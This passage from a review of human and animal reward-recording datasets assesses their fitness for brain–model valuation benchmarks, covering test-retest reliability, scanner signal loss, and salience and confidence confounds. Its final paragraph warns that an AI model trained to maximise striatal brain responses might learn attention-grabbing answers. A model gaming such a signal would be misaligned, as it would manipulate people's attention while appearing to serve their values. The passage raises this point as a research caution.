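Standardisation also reduces the differences between animals. The IBL mice came from a single inbred strain, and the laboratories recorded only from animals that had reached a set standard. Meshulam and colleagues acknowledge that reducing individual differences in performance limits what the recordings can show about reward rates. Differences between individuals are a large part of what a valuation benchmark for people should capture.

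Matching brain areas across species is another source of uncertainty. A score for the mouse orbital cortex is informative about the human orbitofrontal cortex only if the two areas have similar functions. The dopamine system is a safer place to start, since midbrain cells respond to reward prediction errors in both Schultz's monkeys and the mice in these studies.

Even there, a direct comparison with people is difficult because the measurements differ. An fMRI voxel in the midbrain combines signals from optimistic and pessimistic cells, and from cells that discount quickly and slowly. Two agents that researchers could easily tell apart using electrode recordings might therefore get the same score on human fMRI data.

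## Reward tasks in large cohorts: thousands of people, a few minutes each

The largest collections of human brain responses to reward come from cohort studies, which scan thousands of people in the same way to find out how they differ. Two of the best known include a reward task. In the Human Connectome Project (HCP), young adults guessed the numbers on hidden cards. In the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, children try to win money by pressing a button quickly. Each person spends only a few minutes on the task, and neither task offers a choice between options of different value.

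### Guessing cards and pressing buttons

HCP's data cover 1,206 people, according to *General functional connectivity*. In its card task, which the Courtois project later borrowed, participants guess whether a hidden number from 1 to 9 is above or below 5. A 5 is neutral. The computer decides each outcome in advance and then shows a number to match, so the guess doesn't affect the outcome. Guesses come in blocks of eight, with six wins in some blocks and six losses in others. Everyone receives the same payment at the end.

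ABCD began with more than 10,000 children aged 9 to 10 at 21 sites, as *Supervised brain node and network construction under voxel-level functional imaging* describes. Its reward task is the monetary incentive delay task. A shape on the screen shows whether the child could win $5 or 20 cents, lose $5 or 20 cents, or neither win nor lose money. After a short wait, a target appears, and the child has to press a button before it disappears. The program adjusts how long the target stays on the screen so that each child succeeds about 60% of the time.

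| | HCP card guessing | ABCD incentive delay |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,206 | about 11,000 at the first scan |
| Minutes per person | about 6 | about 11 |
| Trials | 64 | 100 |
| Stakes | win $1 or lose $0.50 | win or lose $5 or $0.20, or nothing |
| What the person decides | above or below 5, with no effect on the outcome | when to press |

If all 11,000 children completed the task, the first round of ABCD scans includes about 2,000 hours of it, more than 20 times the total for Super Mario Bros. in the Courtois recordings. But nobody's choices in either task show how much they value an option. Response speed is the closest substitute, since children may press faster when more money is at stake, but it also depends on reflexes and attention.

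### What five cues can test

The incentive delay task is better suited to reward prediction errors than to subjective value. Suppose that a child expects to succeed 60% of the time whatever the cue:

| Cue | Expected money | Error after success | Error after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $5 | +$3.00 | +$2.00 | −$3.00 |
| Win 20 cents | +$0.12 | +$0.08 | −$0.12 |
| Nothing at stake | $0 | $0 | $0 |
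| Lose 20 cents | −$0.08 | +$0.08 | −$0.12 |
| Lose $5 | −$2.00 | +$2.00 | −$3.00 |

A child who avoids a $5 loss receives no money, but the prediction error is the same as for winning $5. A brain region that tracks prediction errors should therefore respond equally to both outcomes, while a region that tracks money received should not. Each cue appears 20 times, so researchers can estimate a noise ceiling, which they cannot do directly for the mixed gambles.

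The small number of cues is a serious problem for encoding models. A regression with many features can reproduce almost any set of five average responses, as long as the AI model's activity differs between cues. A model that represented the money at stake and a model that represented only the shapes could get the same score. Holding out one cue would leave only four for fitting. A stricter test would check whether brain responses follow a single number from the AI model, such as its estimate of what each cue is worth, but it would still have only five data points.

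### A reliable group average can hide unreliable individuals

Cohort studies need measurements that distinguish one person from another. Researchers usually check this by scanning people twice and calculating an intraclass correlation (ICC). Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024), in *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, use a version that can be written as:

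ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

An ICC of 1 means the differences between people are the same in both scans. *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* gives the usual labels: poor below 0.4, fair from 0.4 to 0.59, good from 0.6 to 0.74, and excellent at 0.75 or above.

Most fMRI task measures have low test-retest reliability. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott et al., 2020) combined 90 experiments with 1,008 people and found an average intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.397. HCP scanned 45 of its participants a second time. For the HCP social task, *Investigating the neural substrates of Antagonistic Externalizing and social-cognitive Theory of Mind* cites ICCs of about 0.13 to 0.37 across brain regions.

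Group results can be very stable despite these figures. Suppose that people's true responses to a $5 cue average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that each scan adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 0.10, which is poor. But the average over 119 people has a standard error of only about 0.03, so a second scan of the same group would give almost the same average. Because nearly everyone responds similarly, the group average is reliable but the response cannot distinguish between individuals.

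Reliable group responses are enough for a benchmark that ranks AI models on how the average person responds, but values differ between people, so a benchmark for subjective value needs reliable measurements of each person. A person's pattern of responses across many options has to be repeatable, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single response does not measure that.

In the example above, suppose that one person's true responses to a range of options have a standard deviation of 0.4, with the same noise. The noise ceiling for that person is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09), or 64% of the variance. A model could therefore be tested well on someone even if their response to the $5 cue is almost useless for measuring how they differ from other people. Benchmark designers should not use the average found by Elliott and colleagues as a noise ceiling.

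The ICC does matter for personalised models like the Shinobi networks, because a model of value fitted to one person can outperform a model fitted to someone else only if the differences between people's brain responses are stable.

### Reliability in the ABCD data

Differences between children in ABCD's task measurements are barely stable. *Longitudinal stability of cortical grey matter measures varies across brain regions* describes the reliability of these measurements as very poor. Across the reward task and ABCD's two other tasks, the average share of stable variance in the regions each task usually engages was about 0.09 within a session and 0.07 over two years.

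Some of the change over two years could be real. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* points out that a retest assumes the true quantity stays the same, which is doubtful for anything that changes as people develop. A 12-year-old may care less about $5 than a 10-year-old does. But reliability within a single session was almost as low, so development cannot be the main reason the retest reliability was low.

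Demidenko and colleagues tested how much of the problem comes from the analysis. They used the incentive delay task in three groups: 119 children from one ABCD site, 81 young adults from the Michigan Longitudinal Study, and 60 older adolescents and young adults from another study. Each participant did two runs in each of two sessions. They analysed the data in 240 ways, combining five levels of blurring, four corrections for head movement, three ways of modelling the wait before the target, and four comparisons between conditions.

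Even the best analyses reached median ICCs of only 0.43 to 0.55 in the three groups. One of the choices that mattered most was what to compare with the response to a winning cue. Reliability was higher when the researchers used the unmodelled parts of the scan than when they used the response to the neutral cue. It was also higher when they blurred the scans more and when they modelled the response to the cue itself.

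The effect of the comparison follows from how subtraction works. If two responses have the same variance and the same reliability, then:

reliability of the difference = (reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

If each response has a reliability of 0.6 and people's responses to the two cues correlate at 0.5, the difference between the responses has a reliability of only 0.2. Subtraction removes what the two responses share, including stable differences between people, and leaves most of the noise.

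However, without the neutral cue, the measured response includes activity from seeing a shape and preparing to press a button, neither of which is specific to reward. Demidenko and colleagues therefore warn that the gain in reliability made the results harder to interpret. Blurring also has a drawback, as it did with the mixed gambles. The team's widest setting for the ABCD data was 8.4 millimetres, close to the width of the ventral striatum. Designers of a valuation benchmark should not choose its analysis by reliability alone.

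### Counting reward recordings in Open-fMIND

HCP and ABCD also restrict access through data use agreements, so a benchmark could not simply include their recordings in a public download. Smaller open datasets avoid this problem. *Open-fMIND* (Barbano, Marraffini and Wassermann, 2026) applied the same processing to 322 of them from OpenNeuro and released the results in November 2026. The collection contains 45,731 scanning runs from 11,379 people, and its list of datasets roughly indicates how much open fMRI data involves reward.

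The counts below classify datasets by title. A dataset counts as reward or choice if its title mentions reward, value, gambling, betting, risk-taking, incentives, auctions, foraging or reinforcement learning. It counts as viewing or listening if its title indicates that people watched or heard films, television, videos, stories, music or speech. The list doesn't give hours, so the estimates assume 6 to 10 minutes per run, which *Toward open sharing of task-based fMRI data* (Poldrack, Barch and colleagues, 2013) gives as the usual length.

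| | Datasets | People | Runs | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or choice | 25 | 602 | 1,766 | 180–290 |
| Viewing or listening | about 24 | about 1,000 | about 2,500 | 250–420 |

Roughly 20 more datasets show people pictures, faces or simple sights and sounds. Including them would widen the gap, but counting by title also misses some reward data. The Michigan Longitudinal Study adds 81 people and 324 runs of the incentive delay task. The "Cognitive Training" dataset is a much larger omission. Its 166 participants chose between sooner and later rewards, and between safe and risky ones, before and after a training programme. It has 2,629 runs, more than the 25 counted datasets combined. Adding these two brings the reward total to 4,719 runs, or about 470 to 790 hours, which is more than the estimate for viewing and listening.

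The main shortage is therefore of shared tasks rather than scanner time. The 25 datasets average about three runs per person, or 18 to 29 minutes, and most use a different task. People bid in auctions, pumped up a balloon that could burst, tasted sweet drinks, or learned movements for a reward. One dataset was used to study the effects of reward on brain activity during sleep. An AI model would need a different set of inputs for nearly every dataset, and few of the resulting scores would measure the same thing.

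Open-fMIND solves part of this problem. It supplies uniformly preprocessed activity for 52 ways of dividing the brain into regions, including several that cover areas below the cortex, so researchers could score the striatum without preparing each dataset. But Barbano and colleagues built it for training models on brain activity and released no behavioural scores. Researchers have to return to the original dataset on OpenNeuro to find out what someone was offered and chose. They should also start from the version without the default noise removal, which filters out signal changes faster than one cycle every ten seconds and could remove some of the response to closely spaced trials.

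Differences between laboratories remain even after uniform processing. Barbano and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of 268 datasets a person came from, using the correlations between that person's brain regions. It was right 60% of the time, compared with less than 0.4% by chance. The datasets differ in their tasks and participants as well as their scanners, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the scanner. If an AI model scored higher on one laboratory's auction task than on another's gambling task, the difference might therefore have little to do with value.

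### How laboratories usually share reward data

Smith, Wyngaarden and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI dataset of social and nonsocial reward processing in young adults*, describe a typical open reward dataset, which is on OpenNeuro but not among the 322. They scanned 59 people, with an average age of 21, to study how responses to reward relate to substance use and mood. Each person did four tasks:

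- **Dividing money.** In 72 trials over 15 minutes, participants chose between two ways of splitting $15 to $25 with someone else, or accepted or rejected a split that someone else had proposed.
- **Sharing winnings.** Participants guessed whether a card was above or below 5, as in HCP, and split wins of $10 and losses of $5 with a friend, a stranger or a computer.
- **Picking a door or a face.** Participants looked for the door that hid 50 cents, or for the person who had supposedly liked their photograph. Half of the 60 trials of each kind ended in a win.
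- **Incentive delay.** As in ABCD, participants pressed a button quickly to win money or avoid losing it.

Only the first task asks people to weigh known amounts. A participant who rejects a split gives up money to avoid an unfair deal, so researchers can use these decisions to estimate how much that person values fairness. But each participant received only 24 proposals, which is few for a precise estimate.

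The variety of tasks is still useful because the same people did all of them. Researchers could fit an encoding model to someone's responses to finding money behind a door, then test whether it predicts their responses to being liked. A model that tracked only the amounts on the screen should fail, since the faces in the second task come with no amounts.

Smith and colleagues share the raw scans, the timing and type of each trial, and the answers to 20 questionnaires, all in a standard format. This is enough for another laboratory to repeat their analyses or try new ones. But the dataset does not include preprocessed responses, a fixed split between fitting and testing data, or a noise ceiling.

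## Why valuation is harder to record than perception

No public recordings of valuation have everything a brain–model benchmark needs, although one human experiment comes close. In *Task state representations in vmPFC mediate relevant and irrelevant value signals*, Moneta, Garvert and colleagues (2023) scanned 35 people while they chose between clouds of moving, coloured dots. Each of four colours was worth 10, 30, 50 or 70 points, as was each of four directions of motion. A cue before each choice showed participants whether colour or motion would earn points.

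The table compares this experiment with other recordings, and with the Natural Scenes Dataset as an example from vision.

| Recordings | Repeats per item | Time per person or animal | Value varied apart from perception | Value regions covered | Real stakes | Usable ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset | up to 3 | up to 33 hours | n/a | n/a | n/a | yes |
| Mixed gambles | none | 0.5 hours | no | yes | one gamble played for money | no |
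| Two-step task | no true repeats | 150 trials | yes | yes | a win or nothing on each trial | no |
| Games with unknown rules | none after the first moves | 0.9 hours | not controlled | partly | bonus for one level | no |
| Courtois games | none | 5–18 hours | not controlled | weak signal below the cortex | game points | no |
| ABCD incentive delay | 20 per cue | 0.2 hours | no | yes | up to $5 per trial | only for five cues |
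| Moneta and colleagues | 4 or 24 | 1 hour | yes | one region released | about 3 cents per choice | possible in one region |
| Mouse wheel task | 6–50 | about 645 trials per session | no | yes | water | yes |
| Monkey juice choices | about 25 | about 630 trials per session | yes | orbitofrontal cortex | juice | yes |

The monkey recordings do best on these six points, but they cover only two animals and about 28 cells per session. The dots experiment has the best design of the human studies. The researchers first adjusted the dots until each participant could recognise every colour and direction about equally fast, then assigned the point values at random. For each participant, one colour and one direction had the same value, so a brain region that tracks value should respond similarly to both. Its main limits are that the task lasted only an hour and the public files contain brain activity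 from only one region.

### The target moves

A photograph of an apple has the same pixels every time, but the apple is worth less to someone who has just eaten three. Activity in value regions changes with this value. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* describes a neuron in a macaque's orbitofrontal cortex that responded to the taste of glucose. The response fell to zero as the monkey drank its fill. The neuron's response to blackcurrant juice hardly fell, and the monkey still wanted the juice.

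People show a similar pattern. According to *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex falls as people eat a food and enjoy it less. Cues that predict the smell of that food also produce weaker responses there and in the amygdala.

Repetition alone need not cause such a fall. *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception* describes an early experiment in which people who had fasted kept rating the smell of orange syrup as pleasant for an hour. When the same people drank 100 grams of glucose dissolved in water, their ratings dropped steeply over the same period.

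The value of a sum of money changes too. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* recorded from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy. Fast electrical activity in the orbitofrontal cortex rose with the value of an offer but was lower when earlier offers had been larger. The same offer can therefore produce a different response later in a session.

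Values also shift even when nobody eats or wins anything. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* estimated how much each snack was worth to people from one choice to the next. These estimates predicted people's choices and response times better than their earlier ratings of the snacks did, and they also better explained activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

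Learning changes values too, as when a video-game player finds out what a key opens.

### How a falling value lowers the ceiling

Suppose a hungry person in a scanner looks at pictures of many snacks, once each in every one of ten rounds, and eats between rounds. The activity of one voxel equals the snack's current value to the person, plus noise. The snacks' average values have a variance of 9, and the noise has a variance of 27. Every snack loses one point of value per round, so a snack that starts at 10 ends at 1, and each snack's ten values have a variance of about 9.

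The usual method treats all change between repeats as noise, so it estimates a noise variance of 27 + 9 = 36. This lowers s² in the ceiling formula from 9/27 to 9/36. The table shows the ceiling as a share of variance.

| | One presentation | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Values stay constant | 25% | 77% |
| Values fall, and the fall counts as noise | 20% | 71% |
| Values fall, and the fall counts as signal | 40% | 77% |

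With single presentations, a model that assumed constant values could explain 20% of the variance and look perfect because it reached the estimated ceiling, although 40% is explainable. A model that also followed the person's appetite could score twice that ceiling. Similarly, Centaur's predictions of people's choices exceeded the estimated ceiling. Averaging the ten presentations makes the ceiling more accurate, but it also removes the change in value that a good model should predict.

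Researchers may struggle to tell a fall in value from tiredness or slow drift in the scanner's signal. The monkey experiment suggests a way to distinguish them. If a person fills up on one food, the response to that food should fall more than the responses to others, whereas tiredness and scanner drift should affect the responses to all the foods.

Some changes in value may also be impossible to predict. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* found that inconsistent choices correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and two other areas that represent value. It suggests that random fluctuations in these areas could cause the inconsistency. If so, a ceiling should count the fluctuations as noise, because no model could predict them from the person's experience. The snack study found that earlier choices influence later ones, which suggests that at least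 some of the change is predictable.

### The target is private

Differences in what people want also limit what researchers can learn by averaging recordings across a group. Suppose any two people's values for a set of snacks correlate at 0.3. The average values of a large group would then explain only 30% of the variance in one person's values. Averaging brain recordings across the group would remove noise but also the other 70% of that person's value signal. Gambles for money hide much of this problem because nearly everyone prefers more money to less.

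Matching options by value would only partly solve this problem, because two equally valuable foods can produce different activity in a value region. Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, found that activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex reflects which reward a person expects. If a researcher compared one person's response to a favourite pizza with another's response to an equally attractive bowl of pasta, the responses could therefore differ because the foods differ.

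Researchers also have to decide how to measure each person's values, and different measures can give conflicting results. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes an experiment in which people ate one of two foods and then chose between cues that predicted the foods' smells. Magnetic stimulation that indirectly disrupted the orbitofrontal network made people keep choosing the smell of the food they had just eaten, but it did not affect their ratings of the smells. A benchmark that relied on ratings would have missed this change in behaviour.

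Even the same person's ratings of the same item vary. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, people rated items twice, and their choices were less consistent when the two ratings differed more.

One person can also represent two values for the same option at once. In the dots experiment, participants answered more slowly when the feature they had to ignore favoured the other cloud, and the delay grew with the number of points that feature would have earned. Activity patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also reflected the ignored value, and the value that counted was harder to detect when the ignored one was high. The evidence from brain activity is indirect, because a classifier trained to identify the ignored value did no better than chance. Still, a benchmark that gave each option only one value would leave out part of what affected people's behaviour.

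### Scanners lose signal where value regions are

The orbitofrontal cortex lies close to air-filled sinuses. *The orbitofrontal cortex* explains that these sinuses distort the scanner's magnetic field, which can warp the image or remove part of the signal. Software can correct much of the warping but cannot recover lost signal.

Researchers can reduce the loss by changing the scanner's settings. Volz, Callaghan and colleagues (2019), in *Maximising BOLD sensitivity through automated EPI protocol optimisation*, used maps of the magnetic field in 138 people to simulate different settings. The best combination for the medial orbitofrontal cortex and a neighbouring area tilted the scanner's slices by 45 degrees and added a small correction to the magnetic field. It raised sensitivity there by 37% on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across people.

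The same settings lowered sensitivity in the amygdala by 26%, and settings that favoured the amygdala lowered it in the orbitofrontal cortex by 21%. Measurements in six volunteers agreed well with the simulations, but Volz and colleagues did not test whether the settings made responses easier to detect during a task.

Two other methods also help:

- **Adjusting the field for one region.** Balteau, Hutton and Weiskopf (2010), in *Improved shimming for fMRI specifically optimizing the local BOLD sensitivity*, adjusted the magnetic field to favour the medial orbitofrontal cortex. This improved the detection of activity there while people held their breath.
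- **Combining several images.** A multi-echo scan takes several images in quick succession after each radio pulse. The early images lose less signal, and the later ones show differences in blood oxygen more clearly. *Leveraging multi-echo EPI to enhance BOLD sensitivity in task-based olfactory fMRI* found that combining them reduced signal loss in both the medial and lateral orbitofrontal cortex.

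Many laboratories now use multi-band scanning, which collects data much faster by recording several slices of the brain at once. It works well for the cortex but can add noise near the centre of the brain, where the striatum lies. *Multi-band FMRI compromises detection of mesolimbic reward responses* (Srirangarajan, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 studies of the incentive delay task, totalling 5,005 people. It compared the response to a cue for a win with the response to a neutral cue in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum. The average effect size was 2.39 standard deviations with ordinary scanning and 0.64 with multi-band scanning.

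Only nine of the studies used multi-band scanning, and newer and larger studies tended to report smaller effects whatever their method. Multi-band studies still reported smaller effects after the researchers controlled for publication date, sample size, age and one scanner setting. The researchers also scanned 12 people with both methods in the same session and found that a weaker signal relative to noise could explain why multi-band scanning detected the response less well. If the scanning method caused the whole difference in effect size, a multi-band study would need about 14 times as many people to detect the response equally reliably.

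Fast scanning takes more measurements of the cortex, which helps research on vision and language, but it may lose signal from the striatum, which research on value needs. This makes it hard to collect one set of recordings that serves both purposes. Moneta and colleagues tilted their slices by 30 degrees to protect the orbitofrontal signal, but even they used fast scanning, recording four slices at a time.

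The dopamine cells of the midbrain are even harder to record. They form clusters only a few millimetres thick, and the voxels in the 12-person comparison were 3.4 millimetres wide, so a single voxel could easily include both dopamine cells and neighbouring cells.

Electrodes avoid these problems, but surgeons place them for medical reasons, usually to find the source of seizures. Few patients have electrodes in the same part of a value region, and almost none have them in the midbrain. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* notes that many studies have had to average across electrodes to report on a region. Averaging can hide differences between neighbouring groups of cells.

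### Small stakes and tired participants

In the dots experiment, 600 points earned €1. The better option was always worth 20 points more, so choosing it earned about 3 extra cents. The mixed gambles involved larger sums, but the experimenters played at most one of the 256 gambles for real. The most attractive gamble offered a gain of 40 shekels or a loss of 5, worth an average of about $4.40. Because it had a 1 in 256 chance of being played, accepting it was worth less than 2 cents.

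People may take choices about small amounts of money seriously, but recordings of those choices cannot show how the brain values a job offer or the loss of savings. A model could match the responses to small amounts and fail on choices that matter more.

Ethics limits how far researchers can raise the stakes for human participants. In *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Shapiro and Grafton (2020) offered 28 people money together with painful electric shocks. Researchers can also ask people to skip a meal, but they cannot threaten serious injury or keep people as thirsty as the mice that work for water in experiments.

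Deep sampling makes the problem worse. At the accuracy Moneta and colleagues report, participants would earn about €35 in an hour of the main task, and more than €1,100 over 33 hours, the length of the Natural Scenes Dataset. Three cents may matter little to someone who has already earned €1,000, and the task may have become boring.

Boredom is a bigger problem in valuation studies than in perception studies because a loss of motivation changes the quantity researchers want to measure. People who look at photographs for 33 hours also get bored, but their eyes still receive the same input.

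### Value or salience?

Salience is how strongly something attracts attention, whether it is good or bad. A large loss has low value but high salience. In a task with only gains, value and salience rise together, because $5 is more valuable than 20 cents and also attracts more attention.

Including losses helps separate expected value from the size of the stake. In ABCD's task, the two are perfectly correlated across the neutral cue and the two cues for wins, but the correlation falls to about 0.15 when the two cues for losses are included. The dots experiment had only gains. Its adjustments made the colours and directions about equally easy to see, but a cloud worth 70 points could still draw more attention than one worth 30.

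When researchers have separated value from salience, some apparent value signals have turned out to follow salience. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* measured brain activity while 18 people anticipated rewards and punishments. Activity in the striatum and anterior insula was high for both very good and very bad outcomes and had no reliable link to value, though a study this small could have missed a weak link.

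*Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* describes experiments in which responses in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, depended on the task. When people had to perform well to win money or avoid losing it, cues for both gains and losses raised activity there, as a salience signal would. When the outcome was certain, cues for gains produced more activity than cues for losses, as a value signal would. A model's score on striatal data could therefore reflect value in one task and salience in another.

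*Salience memories formed by value, novelty and aversiveness jointly shape object responses* used objects that were bad but not salient. Monkeys learned that some objects led to a salty taste and others to a delay. When they could choose a neutral object instead, they avoided the objects linked to the salty taste 88% of the time and those linked to the delay 78% of the time. But neurons in the outer prefrontal cortex and part of the basal ganglia responded to these objects much as they did to neutral ones. These neurons are outside the four value regions, but the same test would work in those regions.

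### Value or confidence?

Bobadilla-Suarez, Guest and Love (2020), in *Subjective value and decision entropy are jointly encoded by aligned gradients*, measured how unsure 104 people from the mixed-gambles study were about each gamble. They calculated the probability p that a person would accept each gamble, then used a standard measure of uncertainty:

uncertainty = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

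The entropy of the choice, in bits, is 1 when a person is equally likely to accept or reject, and about 0.29 when one answer has a probability of 95%. Lower entropy means higher confidence.

Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and amygdala followed confidence more strongly than value. In the nucleus accumbens, the difference was not significant. A model that represented only how easy each decision was could therefore score well in one of the best-known value regions.

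Differences between people could help to separate value from confidence. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.57 between participants. Someone who accepts most gambles is most confident about the best ones, while someone who rejects most gambles is most confident about the worst. A model of confidence and a model of value should therefore make opposite predictions for some people.

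Timing can also help distinguish value from confidence. Shapiro and Grafton separated the moment people saw an offer from the moment they committed to an answer. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked value at the first moment and confidence at the second. In many experiments, these moments are so close together that fMRI is too slow to separate them.

The same area also responds to confidence when nothing valuable is at stake. Gherman and Philiastides (2018), in *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions*, found this response when people judged which way dots were moving. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* found that offering incentives disrupted these confidence signals, so researchers cannot assume that the effects of incentives and confidence simply add up.

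### Attention, response time and movement

Value affects what people look at and how fast they act. *Representations of Value in the Brain* reports value-related activity across the brain, even in visual cortex, and suggests that value may adjust other processes such as perception. A high score in visual cortex could therefore reflect attention to valuable objects.

In the dots experiment, people responded faster when the better option was worth more, although the researchers had made the features about equally easy to recognise. Researchers can remove the effect of response time from brain recordings, but this may also remove part of the effect of value. Similarly, in the mixed gambles, removing the effect of the amounts on the screen may also remove part of the effect of value.

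Response times can also create signals that look like part of a decision. In *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. People chose between two consumer goods at a time, then rated how much they liked each pair and how confident they were in their choice. One pattern of activity began when the goods appeared and varied with how much people liked the pair overall. Another came before the response and varied with how easy the choice was.

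Many theories say that the brain builds up evidence for an option until the evidence reaches a threshold. Neither pattern behaved like such a build-up. Frömer and colleagues found that activity caused by the appearance of the options can look like a build-up when researchers align the recordings to the response. When they reanalysed four earlier studies and separated activity related to the options from activity related to the response, the apparent build-up before the response disappeared.

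Movement raises similar doubts about dopamine. *Beyond reward prediction errors* argues that earlier studies rarely measured how animals moved and usually restrained them. A restrained animal's brain can still send commands to move, so activity that looked like a prediction error could have been related to movement.

*Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons* (Lee, Mattar and colleagues, 2019) tested whether apparent movement signals in mouse dopamine neurons were really prediction errors about particular actions. It rejected this idea because the signals depended on which side the mouse chose in a way that prediction errors could not explain. A benchmark for these neurons would need to account for both movement and prediction error.

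However, subtracting movement-related activity from a recording can remove too much. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* found that dopamine peaks in mice predicted changes in licking even when no cue had appeared. It proposes that the prediction error produced by a cue drives licking. If so, removing all licking-related activity would also remove part of the prediction error.

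Value signals can be real despite these confounds. Neural activity and value both change slowly, so they can also correlate by chance. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* checked for this by applying stricter tests to recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus. Slow changes could not fully explain the signals for the value of actions, although these signals were mixed with others related to the decision.

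Some well-known reward signals fail a direct test of whether they track value. *The reward positivity is insensitive to reinforcer devaluation* reports that people rated a food as less pleasant after eating it, but a standard EEG response to rewards did not change. That response may still be useful for studying learning, but a benchmark should not treat it as a measure of how much someone wants the food.

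### Data that researchers share only in part

Moneta and colleagues released more than many laboratories do. Their public files include behaviour, anatomical scans, processed brain activity from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the results of several analyses, which is enough to check the paper's findings. Anyone who wants the raw whole-brain recordings has to contact the researchers.

The public files are not enough for a benchmark. They leave out the striatum, one of the main value regions, and visual cortex, which is needed to test whether a model predicts value signals in particular or brain activity in general. Other teams also cannot repeat the early processing, and the released activity is already blurred by 4 or 8 millimetres.

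Another difficulty is that the researchers selected 998 voxels because their activity rose with expected value in the same experiment. This is reasonable for studying how a known value signal behaves, but it makes the region look more closely related to value than one chosen in advance would. It also excludes nearby voxels that might represent value in a more complicated way.

Privacy and file size are both reasons to limit access to brain scans. But requests to the original laboratory are a poor basis for a public benchmark, because researchers change jobs and different teams may receive different versions of the data.

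### How much of the gap is due to difficulty?

Vision and language researchers face some of the same problems. A story is less surprising the second time, so repeated listening changes the response researchers want to measure. People also interpret films differently, and their attention wanders. Three of the four studies Frömer and colleagues reanalysed were about perception, so the false build-up of evidence is not specific to value.

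Signal loss also affects brain areas involved in language. In simulations, Volz and colleagues found that better settings could raise sensitivity by 44% at the front tips of the temporal lobes, which help people understand the meaning of words. The gain in the orbitofrontal cortex was smaller. Researchers have still built language benchmarks by repeating one test story and accepting poor signal in some places.

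Money and habit probably explain part of the gap. Donoso describes the available brain recordings as heterogeneous and expensive, but this is also true of recordings for vision. The open datasets on reward and choice contain an estimated two to three times as many hours of scanning as the Natural Scenes Dataset. Laboratories could have used those hours to scan a few people doing one task.

More scanning time would solve some of the problems in the table, such as the lack of repeats. Researchers would still need to measure value throughout the experiment, because they cannot find out later how hungry a participant was on a particular trial. With perception, they can show an old photograph to a new AI model years later.

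## What a shared valuation dataset would need to contain

Several researchers have asked for brain recordings of people wanting things and choosing between them. Most of these researchers want to train AI models on the data, but a benchmark would need many of the same recordings.

### Who has asked for the data, and why

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) considers ways neuroscience could make AI safer. One is to work out the brain's reward functions, the rules that determine how rewarding an outcome is, and build the useful ones into AI. In most experiments, experimenters hand out rewards in fixed amounts. Mineault and colleagues point out that real rewards arise inside the brain, combine many drives such as hunger and affection, often shrink as a person gets more of them, and change over a lifetime. For example, after a young songbird memorises its tutor's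 song, its dopamine cells fire more when its own singing sounds better than expected, even though nobody rewards it.

They consider the incentive delay task and similar laboratory tasks poorly suited to studying such rewards, because each isolates a single mechanism. They want recordings of people making decisions in natural situations.

One way to infer rewards is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make someone's behaviour sensible. The difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Someone who takes the stairs may want exercise or may dislike lifts. Recordings of prediction errors could narrow the possibilities, because the formula for the error can be rearranged to give the reward:

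reward = error − γ × V(now) + V(before)

If a player expected 4 points, the prediction error is +6 points, and no more reward will follow, then the reward was worth 10 points. Real recordings measure the error in spikes or blood oxygen instead of points, so researchers would also need a separate measure of what the player expected.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) classified the tasks in 21 existing datasets with many hours of brain imaging per person and found that most concerned vision and language. Many other studies cover reward, decision-making and motivation, but they are typically short and test one hypothesis.

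One proposal is to collect three kinds of data: estimates from cognitive models fitted to very large behavioural experiments, records of how people reach a decision (such as eye movements or thoughts spoken aloud), and brain recordings paired with behaviour. Its first milestone is about 500 hours of well-labelled, accessible recordings, because other laboratories have widely reused datasets of about that size. The proposal acknowledges that nobody knows how much brain data is needed to train an AI model. Its priorities include social reasoning and emotional intelligence but not valuation, so a team could follow it and still record few people weighing up rewards.

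Donoso, who works at the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, rates the amount of research on training AI models with valuation signals as low, compared with medium for perception. He proposes recording people's brains while they rate an AI model's answers. In simplified form, training would then maximise:

predicted rating + α × brain signal − β × distance from the original model

The weights α and β determine how much the last two terms count. If people rated two answers equally but one produced more activity in the ventral striatum, training would favour that answer. However, the striatum can respond to salience as well as value, so the model might learn to write attention-grabbing answers. Researchers would need recordings that separate value from salience before they could use the signal safely.

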